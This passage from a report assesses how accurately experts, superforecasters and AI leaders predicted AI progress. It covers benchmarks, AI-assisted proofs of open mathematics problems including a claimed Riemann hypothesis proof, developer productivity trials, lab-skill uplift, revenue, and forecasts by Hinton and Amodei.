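The choice of benchmark affects which forecasting errors are possible. Organisers often choose a test on which AI still scores low, as with ARC-AGI. Because a record score can't fall, a starting score of 6.9% leaves far more room for results to exceed a forecast than to fall short of it. Low forecasts are therefore likely to look worse than high ones, even if forecasters have no bias. The AI Digest survey had the reverse problem with SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had already reached 71.7% and had little room to rise.

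Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of release, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. A forecast of a benchmark's score in five years may therefore show only whether the forecaster expected it to be saturated by then.

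Forecasts can also be misread because of how a question is worded. In LEAP's first survey, experts read about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress by the end of 2030, and estimated what share of the panel would later choose each as the best description. Their average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first presented as a plain probability and then corrected. Two experts could both answer 23% while expecting very different futures. One may be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The other may think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will.

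Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed substantial progress, and that the survey offered nothing slower. In that scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the *best* match, so someone who expected less could still choose "slow". That is a fair defence of the question, but a reader who sees only the results may think that everyone who chose "slow" expects all of this by 2030.

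Wording can matter even more when people forecast unlikely events. In 2023 the institute reported an experiment in which people estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events. No forecast in this section changed nearly as much after new evidence about AI.

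### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

So far there is no evidence that people who predict next year's benchmark scores well are also the best at predicting the next few decades. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how worried participants were about long-term risks.

The AI Digest survey can't settle the matter either. AI Futures Project noted that the group was about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence. The group's accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show that AI is on course for 2030, because respondents with later dates predicted the scores just as well. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of the researchers Eli Lifland,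 whose median date for artificial general intelligence was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expected it to take several decades. Much of their disagreement was about how well benchmarks measure progress towards it.

The next group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will score 2.2 points worse than the experts on the logarithmic scale, and if he doesn't, they will score less than 0.1 points better.

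## Mathematics as a test of expert expectations

An open problem in mathematics leaves much less room than a benchmark does for argument about what is being measured. Mathematicians state the problem years or decades before anyone solves it, and a correct proof settles it, no matter who finds the proof or how. Programs could pass the Winograd challenge by picking up clues in the wording, but an unintended shortcut doesn't make a correct proof any less valid.

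Computers can also check proofs. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write the statement of a theorem and every step of its proof, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step does not follow. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page of open problems lists some whose solutions an ordinary program can test without Lean. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid with 668 rows and columns of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the places. Nobody knew of one when Epoch AI listed the problem, but a computer could check a proposed grid within seconds.

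The test has weak points. A problem that seems open may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by Paul Erdős, but it had only found solutions that others had already published. A company can also try thousands of problems and publicise only the ones its model solves.

### What people expected

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, when no model could solve more than about 2% of its problems. It also published comments from mathematicians who had seen some of the problems. Fields Medallist Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI for "several years at least". In July 2025 Epoch AI added a much harder set, Tier 4.

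Later that summer, the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, and the Riemann hypothesis was among the other six. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, and the three groups gave similar forecasts.

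The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports wide disagreement about 2040, with a quarter of the experts giving 30% or less and another quarter giving 81% or more.

History offers a comparison. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them remained open a century after somebody proposed them. If the six remaining problems each had that half-life and were independent, the chance of somebody solving at least one within *t* years would be

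1 − 2^(−6*t*/100).

| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 20% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 47% |

The median expert's figures for 2027 and 2030 are almost the same as an estimate made without considering AI. But the panel's question also required AI to have played a substantial part in the solution and the Clay Institute to have reported it, so the experts must have expected AI to speed up mathematics somewhat, but not by much before 2030.

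Those requirements mattered a great deal to Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of LEAP, who explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Institute considers a problem solved only after the solution has been published in a suitable outlet, two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but he gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median, and 80% for 2040. The biggest influence on his forecast was a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half.

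Sceptical panellists pointed out that gifted school students can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. AI had solved fewer than 10% of the Tier 4 problems. Several panellists thought that language models could not make the necessary conceptual advances and that success would need entirely new designs. A mathematician on the panel wrote that AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only ones that "would be very easy for top working mathematicians". Another panellist quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the Millennium problems.

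Optimists cited Hassabis, the Olympiad gold medals and the fact that computers can check mathematics. One thought the Riemann hypothesis was especially well suited to exploration with AI.

As late as July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. Just before the proof appeared, their forecast had only moved up to about 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

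### From exam questions to open problems

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. Early in 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, or 31%, up from a previous best of 19%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found no evidence that the model had learned the answers. OpenAI had access to 28 of the problems and their solutions, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of those, along with ten of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept from the company.

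Joel Hass, one of the problem writers, suggested a harder version of his problem, and the model solved that too. Another writer, Jay Pantone, accepted the answers to his two problems but noted that the models had used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. A benchmark that grades only the final answer allows such shortcuts, so Tier 4 was a less strict test than an open problem that requires a proof.

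In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4 and solved the one remaining problem in it that no earlier model had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the set saturated. Tao had estimated "several years at least" for an easier set of problems, but AI reached this score on the harder set less than two years after his comment.

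By then, AI had moved on to problems without known answers. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten such problems that an internal version of Astra had found. According to the company, finding all ten cost roughly $2,000 at its prices for an existing model (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In September OpenAI announced that it had answered a key question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A blog post collected on Planet Musings recalls early rumours that OpenAI had solved the equations themselves, which would have been a much larger achievement.

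On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The company said that almost all of the results came from a single AI agent given a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI said the model had fully solved 63% of the problems (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of them. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research mathematics.

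They also put the number of problems the model had attempted at about 4,000, which means it made progress on roughly 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. Specialists had failed to solve these problems, so the success rate shouldn't be judged like an exam score. Each result took an average of only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

The Lean proofs did not remove all doubt about the release. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website. The listed results range from limits on what fast algorithms can achieve to a proof that at least six colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share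 a colour.

It is harder to say how important the results were as a group. Leech and colleagues mention that the results include solutions to 90 problems on a "top 500" list of open problems. But language models ranked that list by comparing problems in pairs, and ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) states that it is not an expert consensus. A later count, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), used how often papers mention each problem. It found in early December that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four. If such problems had a half-life of 100 years, about one of the 100 would be expected to be solved every year and a half.

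Counterexamples, which can need more searching than insight, made up only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that these zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2.

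Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions along the edges of the strip, and these regions get narrower further up. One of OpenAI's papers proved that no zero in the strip has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. As a result, the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis would reduce this bound to roughly *x*^(1/2). For primes below 10¹⁶, the two bounds are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

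On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis and a more general version. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). In the note, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge recalled that he wanted to combine two ideas already present in a simpler setting, that he steered the work to the right counterpart of that setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline of the work began with a result OpenAI had announced on 6 October and ended on 16 November.

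Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof, but this one took a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified that the proof was correct. The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis vetted by experts, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled his code, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Two of these programs have been formally proved to never accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent.

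In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his own checks, which he ran at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The choice of problem makes this result stronger evidence than the October release. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of the dangers of AI, argued in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance more often than any other problem as a sign of dangerously capable AI, so it was no longer reasonable to suspect AI companies of picking famous problems that happened to be easy for AI.

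### What mathematicians say they misjudged

Two weeks before OpenAI's October release, the mathematician Antonio Auffinger wrote *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026), a guest post for Tao's blog. He remarked in passing that no mathematician could predict where the field would be in two years, or even in three months.

After the release, the website Proofs and Prompts invited mathematicians to send short reactions. In its *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction". The number theorist Frank Calegari had misjudged something narrower, the order in which the results would come. Leech and colleagues quote him as writing that "no one ever imagined" proving the partial result without also proving the full hypothesis. The full proof followed six weeks later.

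Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, had expected something like this to happen about a year later. Almost all the major open problems in his field were on the list. He had tried one of them many times with ChatGPT and guessed that he lacked the newest model or enough computing power. Wu was therefore wrong mostly about timing, and he had formed his view with weaker tools than OpenAI was using.

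Roman Sauer was surprised to find his own favourite technique, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, in the model's solutions to two problems that seemed unrelated. He concluded that mathematicians should not retreat to whatever they currently regard as the human part of their work, because that part would keep shrinking. Wu noticed some people retreating in this way by still claiming that the solved problems in their fields had not been very important, which is another example of the AI effect.

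Others were more concerned about the effect on mathematics than about what they had got wrong. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Henry Wilton thought that publishing so many solutions at once could destroy the mathematical community, which uses open problems to set goals and measure progress. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, recalled spending years on some of the solved problems in the 1990s and early 2000s without success. He declined to comment further until he had had time to think.

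A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) pointed out that the group did not speak for the profession, and compared its complaint to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his new identities. Aaronson nevertheless wanted mathematicians to keep pressing AI companies to behave better.

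The Riemann proof affected people in a different way because the problem had been part of mathematics for so long. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) compared the news to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window had disappeared. He thought the proof might be his subject's "Move 37", after a move by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake. He expected people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

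These are first impressions from people who chose to write them down, so we can't infer from them what a typical mathematician had expected. But they show that several different mistakes led mathematicians to be surprised.

### Whether the experts failed

The Metaculus date of 2035 is weak evidence that experts cannot forecast AI, because many forecasters on the site enter a number and don't return to it. Mowshowitz assumed that an up-to-date forecast would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026. A related question shows how little such forecasts can change. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when AI will solve a Millennium problem alone and a peer-reviewed journal will publish the result. In August 2025, the median of 18 forecasters was August 2035. By June 2026, after the rapid progress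 on Tier 4, the median of 17 forecasters had moved four months later, to around December 2035.

It is fair to defend the forecasters' judgement by pointing out that their predictions were out of date, but that doesn't make the forecast itself any better. A reader who checked the Riemann question in early November would have found a date of about 2035, even though Anthropic had reported progress on the hypothesis in August and September and OpenAI had proved its partial result in October.

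A median forecast also doesn't show how likely forecasters thought an early date was. The median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, so one early proof hardly refutes that forecast. The most optimistic tenth of the experts gave at least 44.5%. If we ignore the Clay Institute's delay, the proof was about four and a half times as likely under the optimists' forecast as under the median expert's. This is a good reason to trust the optimists more than before, but someone with strong grounds for doubting them could still do so after a single result.

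The many other problems solved in 2026 add less to the case than the same number of independent surprises would, because a single advance can produce many surprises at once. The same was true of the four AI questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

Secrecy also made forecasting harder. OpenAI's results came from an unreleased model, and djbinder notes that Alpöge worked with internal versions of Claude. A mathematician who tested the public models could judge them correctly and still misjudge what the companies had. But the panel's question was about the future, and forecasters should have allowed for models that did not yet exist or were unavailable to them. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, described the public record fairly in an interview with Epoch AI early in 2026. He called Olympiad gold "a pretty good baseline" for the hardest problems AI could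 solve, and also discussed a few open problems that AI had helped with. As a forecast for the autumn, that baseline would have been far off.

The results of 2026 undermined the experts' reasons more than their percentages. Success in 2026 is consistent with a forecast of 20% by 2030, but not with a claim that language models *cannot* do creative mathematics. One panellist had argued that language models could only recombine patterns they had already learned, so they could not solve the Millennium problems if these all needed insights absent from the training data.

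Defenders of this view can say that the proofs recombined known ideas. Alpöge said his argument descended from one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and in its paper on the partial result, OpenAI presented its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But if recombining known ideas is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the panellist was wrong to expect the lack of deeper insight to hold AI back for long. Defenders would do better to argue that the new models are no longer "current" language models, though outsiders can't check this, just as they can't for the AAAI survey.

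The optimists' forecasts were less accurate than the result suggests. Hassabis's year and a half ended in July 2026, and the Riemann proof came four months later from a rival company. Mayland took the remark seriously and roughly doubled the usual forecast for 2030, but still gave the event less than an even chance of happening by then. Claude did worst, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. It put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its main mistake was to overlook the possibility that someone was asking because the proof had already appeared.

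### The market on P versus NP

After the proof, some forecasters raised their expectations sharply. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within a week, the implied chance on a real-money prediction market that somebody would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%.

Probability theory limits how far one piece of news can justify such a move. Let *N* be a solution to P versus NP before 2028 and *R* the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026. Then

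P(*N* | *R*) = P(*R* | *N*) · P(*N*) / P(*R*) ≤ 0.05 / P(*R*).

To reach 50%, traders must have thought beforehand that *R* had at most a 10% chance. If they gave it exactly 10%, they must also have been certain that P versus NP would not be solved by 2028 unless the Riemann hypothesis was proved first. If they gave it 5%, they needed only to think that a solution by 2028 had a 50% chance of coming after a Riemann proof. A large jump was therefore defensible only for people who had considered that proof very unlikely.

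Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction, but he also thought the old price of 5% had been too low, so part of the jump was a correction. He had no strong view on the new price for 2028. He objected most clearly to how the market spread its probability over time. He considered its 16% chance of a verified solution within the next 37 days too high, and its odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low. Traders had apparently taken one proof as a sign that the next was imminent, when it was better evidence that such proofs would come within a few years.

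### A proof that nobody has read

For some purposes, it is enough to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Yates notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these became unconditional in November without anyone needing to understand the proof.

Other uses of a proof depend on the ideas in it. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but was sure that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind them could do all sorts of new things, some of them useful. A certificate from Lean doesn't help them understand those ideas, or work out which of the 17 million lines contain a new idea and which are routine. Aaronson acknowledged that mathematicians could leave this work to AI too, but he wanted to keep human understanding at the centre of the subject.

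Within two days, with the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page explanation of the proof in the style of ordinary number theory. The draft relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright, although the Lean code proves the theorem in full. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. They also published a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines, which is still far longer than any paper.

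Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the proof still lacked a complete explanation for human readers and recognition from the Clay Institute. The institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, so someone must first write that explanation as a paper, and the two-year wait begins only after it is published. LEAP's question requires credible reports from the institute that AI has found a solution or substantially assisted, which could come before the prize. But if the institute says nothing until its own conditions are met, the question for the end of 2027 will resolve as "no", more than a year after the proof.

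## Forecasts of what AI would do for work, science and business

Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis years earlier than forecasters on Metaculus had expected. But people have often overestimated how much AI will help somebody do a job. In the best-documented case, from 2025, software developers, economists and AI experts all expected AI to make work faster, but it made it slower.

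### The trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had contributed to theirs for an average of five years.

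Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, with equal odds. Otherwise, the programmers would probably have used AI on the tasks that suited it, making the tools look better than they were. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, but they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which were then among the best available.

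The trial measured the percentage change in completion time,

*S* = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI forbidden] − 1,

where E stands for the average. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result work out as follows:

| Source | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 minutes |
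| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been small. But even a 2% slowdown contradicts all three forecasts. The outside experts had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn at least $50 for an accurate answer, so they had some reason to think about their forecasts.

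The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they were wrong about whether AI would make the tasks shorter, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Some said that working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken easier work for faster work, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on that point.

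Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five: the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors have. The trial was too small to test these explanations properly.

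The trial also tested experts on projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. In a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant reported keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. The participant had also left out large, open-ended new work, where AI might have helped more. A reader replied that this sounded like a search for reasons to dismiss the result. The suspicion was understandable, since the trial had just shown that participants' impressions of AI were unreliable. But developers also withheld tasks from METR's next experiment, on a larger scale.

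### The same question a year later

The participant had also written that anyone who cited the result three months later would be making a mistake. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

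Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned by coin toss to be done without AI. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

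METR therefore called its data an unreliable signal. Based on conversations with participants, it judged that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The 19% slowdown is poor evidence about how AI affects programmers now, though it remains good evidence for judging the forecasts people made in 2025.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of data in an hour instead of two days, but the display may hardly matter to the project, and the researcher would not have built it without AI.

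On one question about value, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. March 2025 was in the middle of the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The survey covered a different group and asked about value rather than time, so the results do not strictly conflict, but the difference is a reason to treat the survey's later figures with caution.

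METR had its own doubts about the reported gains. Its employees, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see the finished work of only two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

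### A trial with novices in a laboratory

In summer 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI for biology, tested whether AI would help novices with laboratory work. It randomly divided 153 people into two groups and gave them eight weeks for the work. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use several language models. The test measured uplift, which is how much people's performance improves when they have access to an AI system.

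Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare their median forecasts with the outcome:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
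| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages amount to roughly five successes among the novices without AI and four among those with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Numbers this small can't rule out a modest benefit or harm, but the median forecast of 27% was clearly wrong, since it would have meant about 20 successes in the AI group.

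The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, mainly because they overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. They expected nearly a third of novices to succeed with only the internet. Their median forecasts for the two groups were ten points apart, compared with eight for the superforecasters, so they expected only slightly more of AI. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how often it went wrong when they were learning.

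The ranking of the forecasters is also uncertain. Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the forecasters' answers, a standard way to check how much a result depends on who took part. The same order appeared in more than 75% of the samples, which they considered robust, but it may have differed in almost a quarter of them. None of their four tests of the differences between groups was statistically significant, and they did not firmly conclude that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the field.

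Forecasters here overestimated how much AI would help a beginner at a laboratory bench, whereas the biosecurity forecasts of the same year underestimated how soon AI would match specialists on a demanding test. Both mistakes make sense if people assumed that high scores and practical help go together. People who think AI knows little will forecast a low test score, but if they think novices mainly lack knowledge, they will expect even a moderately knowledgeable AI to help novices a great deal.

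After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had gone from expecting a large effect to expecting a low success rate that would rise very slowly. They may have overcorrected, because the trial gives little evidence about models that came out after the summer of 2025.

### Revenue and public concern

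Respondents to the AI Digest survey, who came close on most benchmarks for 2025, also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at the end of that year. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

Epoch AI considered whether the survey itself had led respondents to guess too low. They might have thought the question was about total revenue for 2025, which would be lower than annualised revenue. But of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year, while the rest were too vague to tell. The survey had also given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at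 about $6.4 billion.

The outdated figure explains less than half of the error. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold revenue growth from the survey's starting point. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still more than $8 billion too low, because revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Many respondents had expected revenue to double or triple, which was too low even though technology companies rarely grow that fast for long.

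Respondents also forecast what percentage of Americans would name computers or advances in technology as the country's most important problem. The figure had been about 0.4% in 2024. The median forecast was 2%, about five times as high, but the result was about 0.6%. Some people who forecast more than 5% thought that job losses and fears about safety would make AI a leading public issue within the year. The measure is narrow, since a person can be very worried about AI and still name the cost of living as the bigger problem.

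The same people therefore underestimated how much customers would spend on AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as pessimists predict. It finds that the survey largely supports him, though revenue may be a counterexample.

The strength of this counterexample depends on why customers pay. A year of fast-growing revenue is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of benefit. It shows that many people and companies expect AI to be worth its price, and they would probably stop paying eventually if it never was. But the developers in METR's first trial would happily have paid for tools that were slowing them down, because they believed the tools saved them a fifth of their time.

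### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

People who build AI see what it can do before anyone else, which should help them forecast its effects. But their reputations, and often their fortunes, depend on it. The most famous failed forecast from an AI builder is Geoffrey Hinton's. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

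The ten years ended in the autumn of 2026. In September 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year. Vacancy rates were also at a record high, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000 a year, about 48% more than in 2015. Regulators had by then approved more than 700 AI products for radiology, so hospitals had many to try.

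Hinton forecast both that neural networks would become very good at reading scans and that hospitals would therefore need fewer radiologists. The networks did become very good at many narrow tasks. But Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans, and teaching. Many AI products also detect only one condition in one type of image and do worse in hospitals that did not supply their training data, and it is unclear who is liable if they miss a tumour. Meanwhile, doctors kept ordering more scans.

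Hinton knew more about neural networks than almost anybody, but his expertise did not extend to radiologists' daily work. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### Dario Amodei and AI-written code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He said it might be writing essentially all code within twelve months, by March 2026, though programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it.

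Amodei did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said that the 90% forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Google was well short of 90% at the time. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI's share of Google's new code was 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, and that engineers had to approve what the AI wrote. EconoTimes also cites an industry survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That definition is looser than Amodei's.

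The forecast was wrong on both dates for code in general, but it was closer than what many of the people who laughed at it expected. Anyone who expected AI's share of code to stay below half through the spring of 2026 was further from Google's figure than Amodei was.

Amodei's position at Anthropic explains why he was partly right and partly wrong. He had the advantage of seeing what the models did for the company's own programmers. But those programmers had the newest models, knew how to use them, and worked for a company that wanted to show what its product could do. He apparently assumed that other companies would catch up in months. Such a forecast also helps to sell a coding tool, although he probably believed it.

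The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how useful the AI is. In METR's first trial, when developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour the work was forecast to take, but they took longer to finish.

### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies have expected AI to have its largest effect on AI research itself, because faster research would produce better models, which could speed up research further. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development at the company. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work but that people remained involved.

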